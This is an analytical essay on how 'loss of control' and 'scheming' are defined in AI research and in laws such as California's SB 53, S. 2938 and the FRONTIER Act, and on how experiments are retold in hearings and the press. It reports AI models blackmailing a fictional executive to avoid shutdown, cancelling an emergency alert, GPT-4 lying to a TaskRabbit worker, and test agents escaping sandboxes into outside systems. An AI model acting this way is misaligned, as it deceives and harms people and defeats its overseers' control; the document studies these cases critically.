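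The *International AI Safety Report*, written for governments by experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, stays close to that view. Its 2025 definition, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers general-purpose AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 edition, regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The new wording includes cases the old one arguably left out, such as when people know how to regain control but would have to shut down much of the internet to do it. The report says such scenarios may occur if systems develop abilities that include evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* on the law firm blog Inside Privacy. An agent that an engineer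 can switch off doesn't meet either definition, whatever it did beforehand.

Other researchers prefer grades. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reviewed the existing definitions in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) to see whether there was enough agreement for policymakers to use one. It found too little, and proposed three levels:

- A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
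- *Bounded* loss of control can cause great damage or suffering, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible.
- *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026), a paper on autonomous agents, needed a definition that a computer could check during an experiment. An agent loses control at time *t* if

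*a*ₜ ∉ *A*(*s*ₜ) and Δ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ≠ ∅

and no safeguard interrupts the change. Here *s*ₜ is the state of the agent's surroundings, *a*ₜ is what the agent does, *A*(*s*ₜ) is the set of actions its operator has authorised in that state, and Δ is the resulting change that an outsider could observe. In words, the agent did something unauthorised and it had a visible effect. An agent that only plans a forbidden action, or tries one and fails because a safeguard blocks it, has not lost control. The definition ignores both intent and severity, so wiping a hospital's records and renaming a file both count if the operator had forbidden them.

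Researchers therefore use "loss of control" for anything from a renamed file to the end of humanity. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* called the term "poorly defined to date", and the study accepts that it technically covers a chatbot getting round one of its guardrails. A legislator who uses the term broadly isn't necessarily misreporting the research, but a reader who knows only the Safety Report's definition could easily be alarmed by that broad use.

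### Scheming in research

"Scheming" has a shorter history and a narrower meaning. In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the term for models that behave well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. Apollo Research's *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024) described AI agents that covertly pursue misaligned goals while "hiding their true capabilities and objectives". Both descriptions involve concealment and a goal the developers didn't intend.

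Scheming differs from other deception in its goal. A coding model may report that it ran a test when it didn't, perhaps because its training rewarded work that looked finished. That is deceptive, but most researchers would want evidence that the lie served a further aim before calling it scheming. Such evidence is hard to get because it requires inferring what the model was trying to achieve.

### California's injury condition

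California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. It requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering it. The law lists four kinds of incident, including loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury".

SB 53 does not define "loss of control." The injury condition makes up for much of this, because a company can usually tell whether anyone was hurt, and lawyers will argue about what "control" means only in the rare cases where someone was. But the state may never hear about a model that escapes its developer's control without injuring anyone.

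The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" in a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Harm from such an incident is separately reportable, so the loss-of-control clause mainly adds smaller incidents, such as a model injuring ten people.

SB 53 doesn't use the word "scheming", but another of its four incidents describes something similar. A developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, so laboratory blackmail tests don't have to be reported. Like the researchers' definitions, this clause covers more than lying, but it is based on how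 the deception affects oversight and doesn't address the model's goals.

### Seven alternatives in S. 2938

On the day SB 53 became law, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any of seven things:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
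- deviates from rules that its designers or operators have set
- changes operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended
- pursues goals that differ from the intended ones
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

The first two items describe ordinary software problems. The fifth is roughly what alignment researchers call misalignment, and the sixth is close to their main worry about control. Only the last mentions harm. A lawyer could argue that "otherwise" implies harm in the first six as well, because it presents them as other ways of behaving unpredictably and harmfully. But the list is joined by "or", so on a plain reading each item is enough by itself.

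The bill defines "scheming behavior" as behaviour by an AI system "to deceive human designers or operators", including by hiding "its true capabilities and objectives" or attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown. The words about capabilities and objectives are almost identical to those in Apollo's 2024 paper, though this doesn't prove that the drafters had read it. The paper describes agents that covertly pursue misaligned goals, but the bill leaves that part out. The term has therefore widened to cover deception of operators in general, and the coding model that lied about running a test would count as scheming under S. 2938.

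S. 2938 would require every developer of a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in the Energy Department's testing programme, and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. These duties would apply whether or not the system had ever acted against instructions. The two definitions, which do not trigger any duty to report, matter later, when the programme collects data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include loss-of-control scenarios, scheming behaviour and attempts at either.

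That is an awkward use for such a broad definition. Suppose a model ignores an instruction once in every 1,000 tasks, independently each time. The chance of at least one "loss-of-control scenario" in 5,000 tasks is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or more than 99%. Nearly every model would get a similar figure, and it would tell Congress almost nothing about which of them might resist being shut down. The testers would probably separate the seven kinds of scenario in their reports. If they didn't, a legislator who read that a model was 99% likely to undergo a loss of control would come away badly misled, and the programme's job includes proposing responses to superintelligence as drastic as "potential nationalization".

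### What the FRONTIER Act took from California

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is much closer to California's SB 53. Its list of critical safety incidents has the same four entries as SB 53's, in the same order and often in the same words. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that it is a shorter, stand-alone version of part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June.

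| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Always |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Always | Always |
| Loss of control | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always |
| Model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Outside tests designed to elicit this, and only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same |
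| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours |

The drafters removed the injury condition from two entries, which suggests that they wanted the government to hear about near misses, not that they had a new theory of what loss of control is. But they didn't replace the condition with a definition. The whole entry now reads "Loss of control of such model", and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, repeats the phrase without explaining it. The vagueness mattered less in SB 53, which also required an injury, but under this bill the term alone would determine whether a company has to file a report.

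The bill has a separate entry for harm from a catastrophic risk, which already covers a model that evades control and kills more than 50 people. Courts usually try not to read one clause as a repetition of another, so "loss of control" presumably includes lesser events, though how much lesser is unclear. The bill requires a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to write criteria for what counts as a "substantial modification" of a model, but it does not require criteria for loss of control. Even if the official did define it, a court would not have to accept that reading after *Loper Bright*.

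A developer that failed to report could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation. The bill sets a higher threshold for the government's strongest power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", a phrase tied to the figures of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion. A dispute over the meaning of "loss of control" could therefore require a company to file a report and pay a fine, but it couldn't by itself lead to a shutdown order.

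### Europe's definition and an antitrust exemption

The EU's Code of Practice does define loss of control. The definition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, refers to risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and lists possible sources of the risk, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. Companies that sign the Code agree to assess this risk in advance for each of their most capable models. But the AI Act, like California's law, requires a report only after harm has occurred. The Act's duty to report applies to a "serious incident", which it defines by results such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure.

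Control has two meanings in a proposal that Representative Bob Latta of Ohio put forward in June 2026. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would exempt AI companies from antitrust law when they share information about certain security risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit a model if they first notified the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission. One of the risks is AI that causes a "loss of operational control over critical infrastructure", such as a power grid or water system. The next clause is about control of the AI itself, and covers its potential to "substantially reduce" the ability of developers, users, auditors or the government to monitor, contain, disable or terminate it. The words "loss of" appear only in the infrastructure clause, though the second clause is much closer to what researchers mean by "loss of control".

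A broad definition would give companies more work under the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules, but more freedom to cooperate with their competitors under Latta's amendment. A company could therefore have reason to ask for a narrow definition in the Act and a broad one in the amendment.

### Three cases under eight definitions

Suppose three things happen at a company whose models are all large enough for these laws to cover.

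First, a coding agent deletes a file from a folder that an engineer has told it not to touch. The engineer restores the file from a backup within minutes. Second, an agent leaves the company's closed test environment and connects to an outside server. Staff notice, switch it off and find that it has harmed nobody. Third, researchers test whether a model will deceive them, and it gives them a false account of what it has done.

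| Definition | Deletes a file | Leaves its test environment | Deceives its developer in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | No | No | No |
| *The Loss of Control Playbook* | Deviation | Deviation at most | Probably not |
| *The Missing Boundary* | Yes | Yes | No, if the only effect is a false statement |
| EU Code of Practice | Weak evidence of the risk | Stronger evidence of the risk | Evidence of a listed source of the risk |
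| SB 53 | No | No | No |
| S. 2938 | Yes | Yes | Yes, as scheming behaviour |
| FRONTIER Act | Unclear, probably not | Probably yes | No |
| Latta amendment | Probably not | Probably yes | Possibly |

The Safety Report's definition excludes all three cases because people never lost control in a way that was hard to reverse. Under SB 53, people may have lost control for a while, but the cases still don't count because nobody was injured.

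S. 2938 includes all three, and its definition is broad enough to cover the deleted file. In that incident, the agent behaved contrary to its instructions and deviated from a rule, which are the first two of the definition's seven items. This has little practical effect, because the incident would enter the government's figures only if it happened during the Energy Department's tests.

The choice of words matters most in the second case. Under SB 53, the company could fix the hole and tell no one. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would probably have to report the incident within 72 hours, because an agent that has left the place its developer meant to keep it is out of the developer's control in an ordinary sense. The company's lawyers could reply that staff never lost control of the agent because they switched it off as soon as they noticed, and the bill doesn't clearly rule that out.

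Whether the third case must be reported depends on the purpose of the test. If the researchers had been measuring how well the model writes software, and it had hidden changes to their monitoring tools, the exception for tests designed to elicit deception would not apply. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would require a report if the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Someone at the company would have to judge whether it did, and could easily make an honest mistake.

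### The July 2026 incident

The second case is a simplified version of a real event. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, reported an intrusion into its systems. Five days later OpenAI published an account acknowledging that models it had been testing were responsible. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four similar cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, as well as an incident at Meta.

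Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in the same week as OpenAI's account of the incident, but the bill's main elements, including incident reporting, were already in the discussion draft seven weeks earlier. The draft gave companies 15 days to report, as California does, and the bill cut this to 72 hours. The news may have encouraged the sponsors to shorten the deadline or to introduce the bill when they did, but they could have done either without it.

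Under SB 53's injury condition, an intrusion like this one into another company's computers isn't a reportable loss of control if it injures no one, however serious it is for the victim. It might still be reportable as deception if the models had misled their developer in the way the law's deception clause describes. The FRONTIER Act's wording would very probably make it reportable as a loss of control, even though the models were still in testing, because the bill also covers models that a company uses internally.

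Researchers don't agree on how to grade such events either. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, describes the year's incidents as the first real-world series of "bounded" loss-of-control cases. It defines loss of control as a scenario in which people "temporarily or permanently" no longer have control over an AI system and its impacts. The incidents meet this definition because it includes temporary loss, but they would not meet the Safety Report's, because the companies apparently regained control without extreme cost. Apollo's middle grade is for events that "can cause great damage or suffering", so the label depends partly on what might have happened. A reader who sees "bounded loss of control" in a briefing could easily think it means damage has already been done.

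In Europe, the incidents have raised the question of whether the law covers testing at all. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. It also reported that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption exempts such tests. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. If those lawyers are right, the Code's careful definition of loss of control would be of little use for the incidents that made people want such a definition.

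### Reporting something that nobody can measure

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects that governments are basing legal duties on things they can't yet measure. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examines OpenAI's June proposal for federal legislation, which would have companies evaluate their models for several severe risks. Khan finds no accepted method for measuring two of these risks, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development. OpenAI proposed that the government's AI centre develop the methods later, together with the companies whose models it would be measuring.

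Khan also doubts that a definition will follow quickly after a law passes. The phrase "critical safety incident" reminded her of a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, it was still unsettled which incidents companies must report, even though cyberattacks are far more familiar than AI systems that escape control.

Her criticism does not apply equally to the two bills in Congress. S. 2938 depends on measurement because its programme would estimate the likelihood of loss of control or scheming for a given model. The available tests for scheming are unreliable, partly because models can recognise them as tests. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary commercial models from ones researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

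The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty is less demanding. A company only has to recognise an incident after it has happened, and the reporting period starts when the company has facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one occurred. People can often recognise that a model has escaped without being able to measure its tendency to escape. The lack of an agreed test is therefore a weaker objection to this duty than the lack of a definition.

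There is also a case for keeping the reporting duty broad. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, and they would lose that information if only injuries had to be reported. Since the first serious failures of a new technology are hard to foresee, a precise definition written in 2026 might leave out the most important incident of 2027. The burden of an unnecessary report is also modest. Under the FRONTIER Act, reports are confidential and must give little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model.

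The comparison with aviation has limits. Pilots who promptly report their own mistakes usually aren't punished, which is a large part of why they report them. The FRONTIER Act offers companies confidentiality but no such immunity. It also imposes daily fines while leaving "loss of control" undefined, so a cautious company might report every disobedient coding agent, making the important cases hard to find, and a less cautious one might decide that none of its incidents qualify. Reporting also gives companies an incentive to have fewer escapes to report. They could train models not to try to escape, but might accidentally train them to try only when nobody is watching, and the number of reports would fall in both cases.

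The drafters could make the definition precise and keep most of its breadth. *The Missing Boundary* shows that a definition can require an unauthorised act with an observable effect without mentioning injury. That alone would cover the deleted file, so a bill would need a further condition, such as that the model left the computer systems in which its developer had confined it. A definition like this would settle the second case without anyone having to measure a tendency or guess at a motive.

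### Where the bills stand, and the White House accord

Of the American texts, only SB 53 is in force. The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee when Hawley introduced it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

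If the FRONTIER Act passes, its broader wording would probably replace California's. Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on frontier developers in areas including incident reporting, and names SB 53 as one of its targets. Khan's main worry about OpenAI's proposal was that Congress might override working state laws before the federal replacement was ready. The FRONTIER Act could create the same problem, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the reporting channel. Unless the state duty continued during that time, companies might have no one to report to.

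On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Under the accord, companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. That last commitment describes the July incident in plain terms, and it gives a clearer answer to the second case than "loss of control" does. If a company's agent gets into an outside server, the company has broken the commitment, whether or not anyone was hurt and however quickly staff switched the agent off.

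The accord creates no legal duty and refers only vaguely to possible future laws. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation in response to a run of safety failures. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was "a start", while David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

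The title of the accord involves another change of meaning. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and asked Congress to put the new term into law. S. 2938 uses "artificial superintelligence" much more narrowly, for AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control. The president's term would also cover a program that sorts mail for the Postal Service. If Congress adopted his usage, Hawley and Blumenthal would need another term for the systems their bill is meant to prepare for.

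## What happens to an experiment when it is retold in a hearing or a newspaper?

Few legislators read the research behind terms such as "scheming". They are more likely to hear about one memorable experiment from a witness or a news report, in a version that takes less than a minute to tell and so leaves out some of the experiment's conditions. The retelling is still fair if it keeps the conditions a listener needs to judge the result. It is incomplete if it omits a condition that would change the listener's conclusion, and false if it describes something that didn't happen.

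### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites, while a human operator had the final say on each strike. Hamilton said the drone learned that the operator was keeping it from earning points. "It killed the operator," he said, as quoted in Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*. He added that "we trained the system" not to do this, and that it then destroyed the communication tower the operator used to reach it.

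There was no drone, training or simulation. The South China Morning Post's *US colonel backtracks on claim that AI drone killed human operator* reports that the story spread on a Thursday and was corrected the next day. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes the notice that the society added to its website on 2 June, in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, though he thought nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

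Silicon UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone ‘Attacked’ Operator* reports that the Air Force gave a different explanation, saying the remarks had been "taken out of context". That is hard to accept, because "we trained the system" is not a hypothesis in any context. The first reports were false, but they quoted Hamilton accurately, and a journalist had good reason to believe the officer in charge of AI testing. The War Zone, a defence news site, compared the anecdote with the *Terminator* films and later added the correction as an update. When Stratton and Kehrt retold the story in a later article, they fairly included the denial.

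The reasoning in the story is sound as far as it goes. Suppose a drone gets 10 points for each of ten missile sites it destroys, and the operator forbids three of the strikes. Obeying earns 70 points, and killing the operator first earns 100. If the designers deduct 50 points for killing the operator, doing so earns only 50, so obeying is better. But destroying the tower that relays the operator's orders carries no penalty, so it still earns 100. Amodei and colleagues described this kind of badly specified objective in 2016, using a cleaning robot as their example.

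But whoever tells the story also chooses how many points each action earns. If the drone earned 11 points for every strike it called off on command, obeying would earn 103 and the drone would have no reason to attack anyone. A thought experiment can show that a scoring rule rewards the wrong behaviour, but not that a trained system would work out that attacking the tower raises its score. An official needs a real case to show that, and a less dramatic one already existed. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that learned to circle in a boat-racing game, hitting the same targets repeatedly, because this scored more than finishing the race.

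### GPT-4 and the hired worker

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a document about the model's risks and safety tests. The card included a short excerpt from a test by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. The test examined whether a model with money and internet access could acquire resources and copy itself. In the excerpt, which Boing Boing (2023) reproduced, GPT-4 asks a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asks whether the sender is a robot. The model reasons that it should not reveal that it is a robot and should make up an excuse, then claims to have a vision impairment.

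The excerpt attracted more attention than ARC had expected, so the team published a log of the whole exchange. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows how much people had helped:

- The prompt told the model that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs, and that its task was to hire a person to open an account with a service that solves them for a fee.
- The researchers supplied a TaskRabbit account, a fake name and a debit card with $250.
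- A researcher did all the browsing, because the team had not yet built a tool for it. The model typed commands, and the researcher carried them out and described each page in text.
- When a CAPTCHA blocked the login, the model proposed delegating it to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that step with a written hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.
- The worker solved two puzzles, but the second answer arrived too late to use. The researcher stopped there, so the model never logged in.

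GPT-4 denied being a robot without being told to, although the researchers had already given it a false human name. It is therefore fair to say that GPT-4 lied to a person to get help, but not that it had the idea of hiring someone or that it got past the CAPTCHA.

Press accounts differed in what they left out or got wrong. The Independent reported that the model had "convinced a human via text message" to solve the puzzle, which is right about the lie but omits the help the model received. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Can Lie on TaskRabbit* described GPT-4 as posing as "a blind worker" on the site, when it was the customer. Futurism overstated the human role by writing that the model "was prompted" to hide that it was a robot. The excerpt said only that ARC had prompted it to reason out loud.

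Journalists couldn't have reported conditions that OpenAI hadn't published, and Vice warned its readers that some of the details were unclear. But many retellings of the hired worker story left out an important qualification that was in the system card. ARC had found that the early versions it tested, including the one in the story, were ineffective overall at copying themselves and acquiring resources on their own.

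In *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, the blogger thinkingaides quotes a retelling that calls it perhaps "most frightening" that the model could hire a human and then lie about it, and wonders how a program that can't solve a CAPTCHA could manage an online payment system. According to the log, which later writers could have checked, the researchers provided the card and one of them did the clicking.

ARC had a legitimate reason to let people help the model past obstacles that seemed trivial. It wanted to explore abilities just beyond what the models of the day could do alone. The team then tightened its method. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), researchers altered an agent's behaviour only to get round its refusals, and the agents completed only the easiest tasks. Commercial agents can now operate a web browser without a person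 doing the clicking, so much of what the retellings wrongly attributed to GPT-4 in 2023 is now ordinary.

Seven months after the story appeared, Executive Order 14110 defined dual-use foundation models partly by their potential to evade human control through "deception or obfuscation". The order does not cite the case of the hired worker, which would have been a convenient example, and researchers had worried about deceptive machines long before GPT-4.

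### The blackmail study

Anthropic first reported its blackmail experiment in May 2025, in the system card for its Claude 4 models. According to the card, Claude Opus 4 "will often attempt to blackmail the engineer" who is about to replace it (quoted in Willison, *Agentic Misalignment*). A month later, Anthropic published a larger study, also titled *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers.

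In the main scenario, a model plays "Alex", an AI agent that handles email at a fictional company. Its instructions give it a goal, such as serving American interests. It then reads that the company is changing direction, that an executive called Kyle Johnson will shut it down that afternoon, and that Kyle is having an affair. The researchers also removed the obvious alternatives by including emails that imply employees have already failed to change Kyle's mind and nobody who could overrule him is available.

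The researchers ran the scenario 100 times per model, then repeated it without the conflict over goals. In the second version, the replacement system had the same goals as the model but worked better.

| Model | Blackmail rate with goal conflict and replacement | With replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
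| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | About 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 0% | About 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone in a control version with neither a threat nor a conflict. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. The researchers also built a scenario they called "extremely contrived", in which Kyle is trapped in a room with too little oxygen and the model can cancel the emergency alert. Of the ten models in the published results, a majority canceled the alert at least half the time. Rates ranged from about 0% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 94% for DeepSeek-R1.

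Anthropic listed several limitations. The models had to choose between failure and harm, whereas real work usually offers other options. The important facts were also close together in the prompt, which may have encouraged the models to use all of them. The company knew of no such behaviour in real use and did not think models tended to blackmail people spontaneously.

The study's language is less cautious in places. It says that models "consistently chose harm over failure", although Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed anyone until the researchers added to the prompt. VentureBeat put the top rate of 96% in its headline and wrote that the systems "deliberately chose harmful actions", which is close to Anthropic's wording. Fortune (2025) fairly summarised the design in one sentence, telling readers that the researchers had limited the models' choices to force certain behaviour. FOX 10 Phoenix's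 *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* led with the most artificial scenario. It also said that models blackmailed more when they "believed" the situation was real. The researchers had tested this only on Claude Opus 4. They measured what the model wrote, which they warned might not reflect its actual reasoning.

### The study in Congress

On 25 June 2025, days after the study appeared, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, Jack Clark, testified to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) described the fictional company, the affair and the blackmail, then added that this was "an extreme experimental situation" and "not yet a behavior we see in the real world". Clark understated the result by saying that Claude attempted blackmail "in some scenarios". His retelling was fair, although he said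 that models from "every major AI lab" behaved similarly without mentioning that their blackmail rates ranged from 0% to 96%.

Clark's conclusion went further than the study. He told the committee that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China", and recommended both federal testing and stronger export controls on chips. The experiment supports the case for testing, but it gives no reason to think that Chinese models are worse. DeepSeek-R1 blackmailed less often than Claude Opus 4, and Alibaba's Qwen3 was among the models least likely to blackmail. The case for export controls therefore depended on Clark's other evidence, such as DeepSeek's weak safeguards against misuse.

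Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, raised the lethal scenario. He asked Clark to confirm that Anthropic had created an AI named Alex and that, when it had the opportunity "to let Kyle the human die", it chose to save itself and "essentially, kill the human" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Clark replied that Anthropic examined its models in "extreme circumstances" and "edge-case scenarios". When Krishnamoorthi pressed for a yes, Clark answered "Correct".

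Krishnamoorthi called it an experiment, but his version was seriously incomplete. Kyle was a character in a set of emails, while Alex was a role that many models played, with very different behavior. Krishnamoorthi also left out the goal the researchers had assigned, which made survival look like the only motive. GPT-4.5's stated justification for cancelling the alert, for example, was that replacing Alex would harm American interests. The answer "correct" then gave his incomplete account the company's backing.

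Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, stressed that the blackmail had happened in an experiment, then asked whether his own computer might turn on him and use his banking data. Clark told him not to worry, because AI companies "do this safety research and publish it openly". The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, agreed with Clark's call for more published research but pointed out that it doesn't explain why Dunn shouldn't worry. Clark could have given a better answer from the study, which reported that no model blackmailed anyone in the control version and that Anthropic had seen no case in real use. Dunn then asked whether Chinese models could behave one way for months and then another. Clark said Anthropic's research had shown that developers could build such "sleeper agents" into a model and that they were very hard to find, to which Dunn replied, "I am not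 sure I feel a lot better."

### Was it only role-play?

Critics objected that Anthropic had staged the result. A few days before the full study came out, Eryk Salvaggio (2025) wrote in *The Black Box Myth* that the testers had "set the stage for drama" and left the model only blackmail or shutdown, so it was no surprise that 84% of its responses in the system card's version described blackmail. On this view, a language model continues whatever text it receives, so it will continue a prompt that reads like a thriller as a thriller.

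About a year later, the White House adviser David Sacks called the study "irresponsible". In Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times until blackmail was "the only logical result", and that the AI was following a form of instruction. He was responding to Betsy Atkins, who chairs an advisory board at Google Cloud and had claimed that every model "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to". Her claim is false, because the scenario gave the models full access to the company's email.

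Sacks was right that the researchers tuned the scenario. Anthropic says it kept changing the prompts to make two of its own models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, more likely to misbehave. But blackmail can't have been the only logical result, since GPT-4o read the same emails and resorted to it only 15% of the time. The researchers also didn't instruct the models to blackmail anyone, and Claude Opus 4 still did so in more than a third of runs when they told it not to.

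Role-play is harder to rule out. In 500 runs, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or in real use. It blackmailed in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested and 55.1% of those where it wrote that the situation was real. A model that was playing along with an obvious test should have shown the opposite pattern. Yet the added question also seems to have reduced blackmail overall. The model blackmailed in about 80 of the runs where it gave an opinion, and even if it did so in every other run, the total would be at most about 30%. Its behaviour evidently depended heavily on how the situation was presented.

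Anthropic's defence is that it found the behaviour "only through deliberate (and voluntary) stress-testing". Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 ordinary conversations. A tester who reads 1,000 of them has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a company with millions of users will encounter it every day. Testers therefore have to construct the situations in which they suspect a model will fail. This is a good reason to stage tests, but it also limits what the results can show:

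frequency in real use = how often such a situation arises × how often the model misbehaves in it

The study measured how often the model resorted to blackmail in a situation its designers had tuned, but not how often such situations arise in real use. If a similar situation arose once in ten million sessions, a 96% rate would mean about one case of blackmail per ten million sessions. When a retelling gives the 96% without the scenario, people may take it as the frequency in real use.

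Sacks also said that a year had passed without "any examples of this behavior in the wild". Then, in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. The incidents support Anthropic's broader inference that a capable agent may cause harm nobody asked for while pursuing a task. They don't confirm its scenario, because the models didn't blackmail anyone and weren't working for ordinary customers. But they make it harder to dismiss staged tests by arguing that nothing similar happens to real computer systems.

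### Did any retelling change a text or a vote?

The June 2025 hearing ended without a vote, and the people who cited the study there already held the views they used it to illustrate. Before he asked about Alex and Kyle, Krishnamoorthi had said in his opening statement that he was working on an AGI Safety Act. Anthropic had favoured export controls and government testing before it ran the experiment.

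California is a better test, because the bill that became SB 53 was still changing while the study was in the news. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025. In an interview with KQED that day, Dario Amodei mentioned that tests of Claude 4 had found responses like "resisting being shut down or blackmailing employees". He was arguing that a company could run such tests and still make money. He presented the behaviour as a test result but left out that the employees were fictional.

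The bill passed that week by 59 votes to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It would have failed only if 19 supporters in the Assembly or nine in the Senate had withheld their votes, and one remark in an interview is very unlikely to have changed that many votes. Anthropic's endorsement as a whole may have helped persuade the governor, who still had to sign the bill.

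One of the two passages in the bill that resemble the experiment includes extortion, the crime closest to blackmail, in the definition of catastrophic risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), shows that extortion was already in the definition a few weeks after the study came out. But the state's failed 2024 bill, SB 1047, had also covered conduct by an AI that would be a crime if a person committed it. The law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage is also far too high to cover a case like Kyle's.

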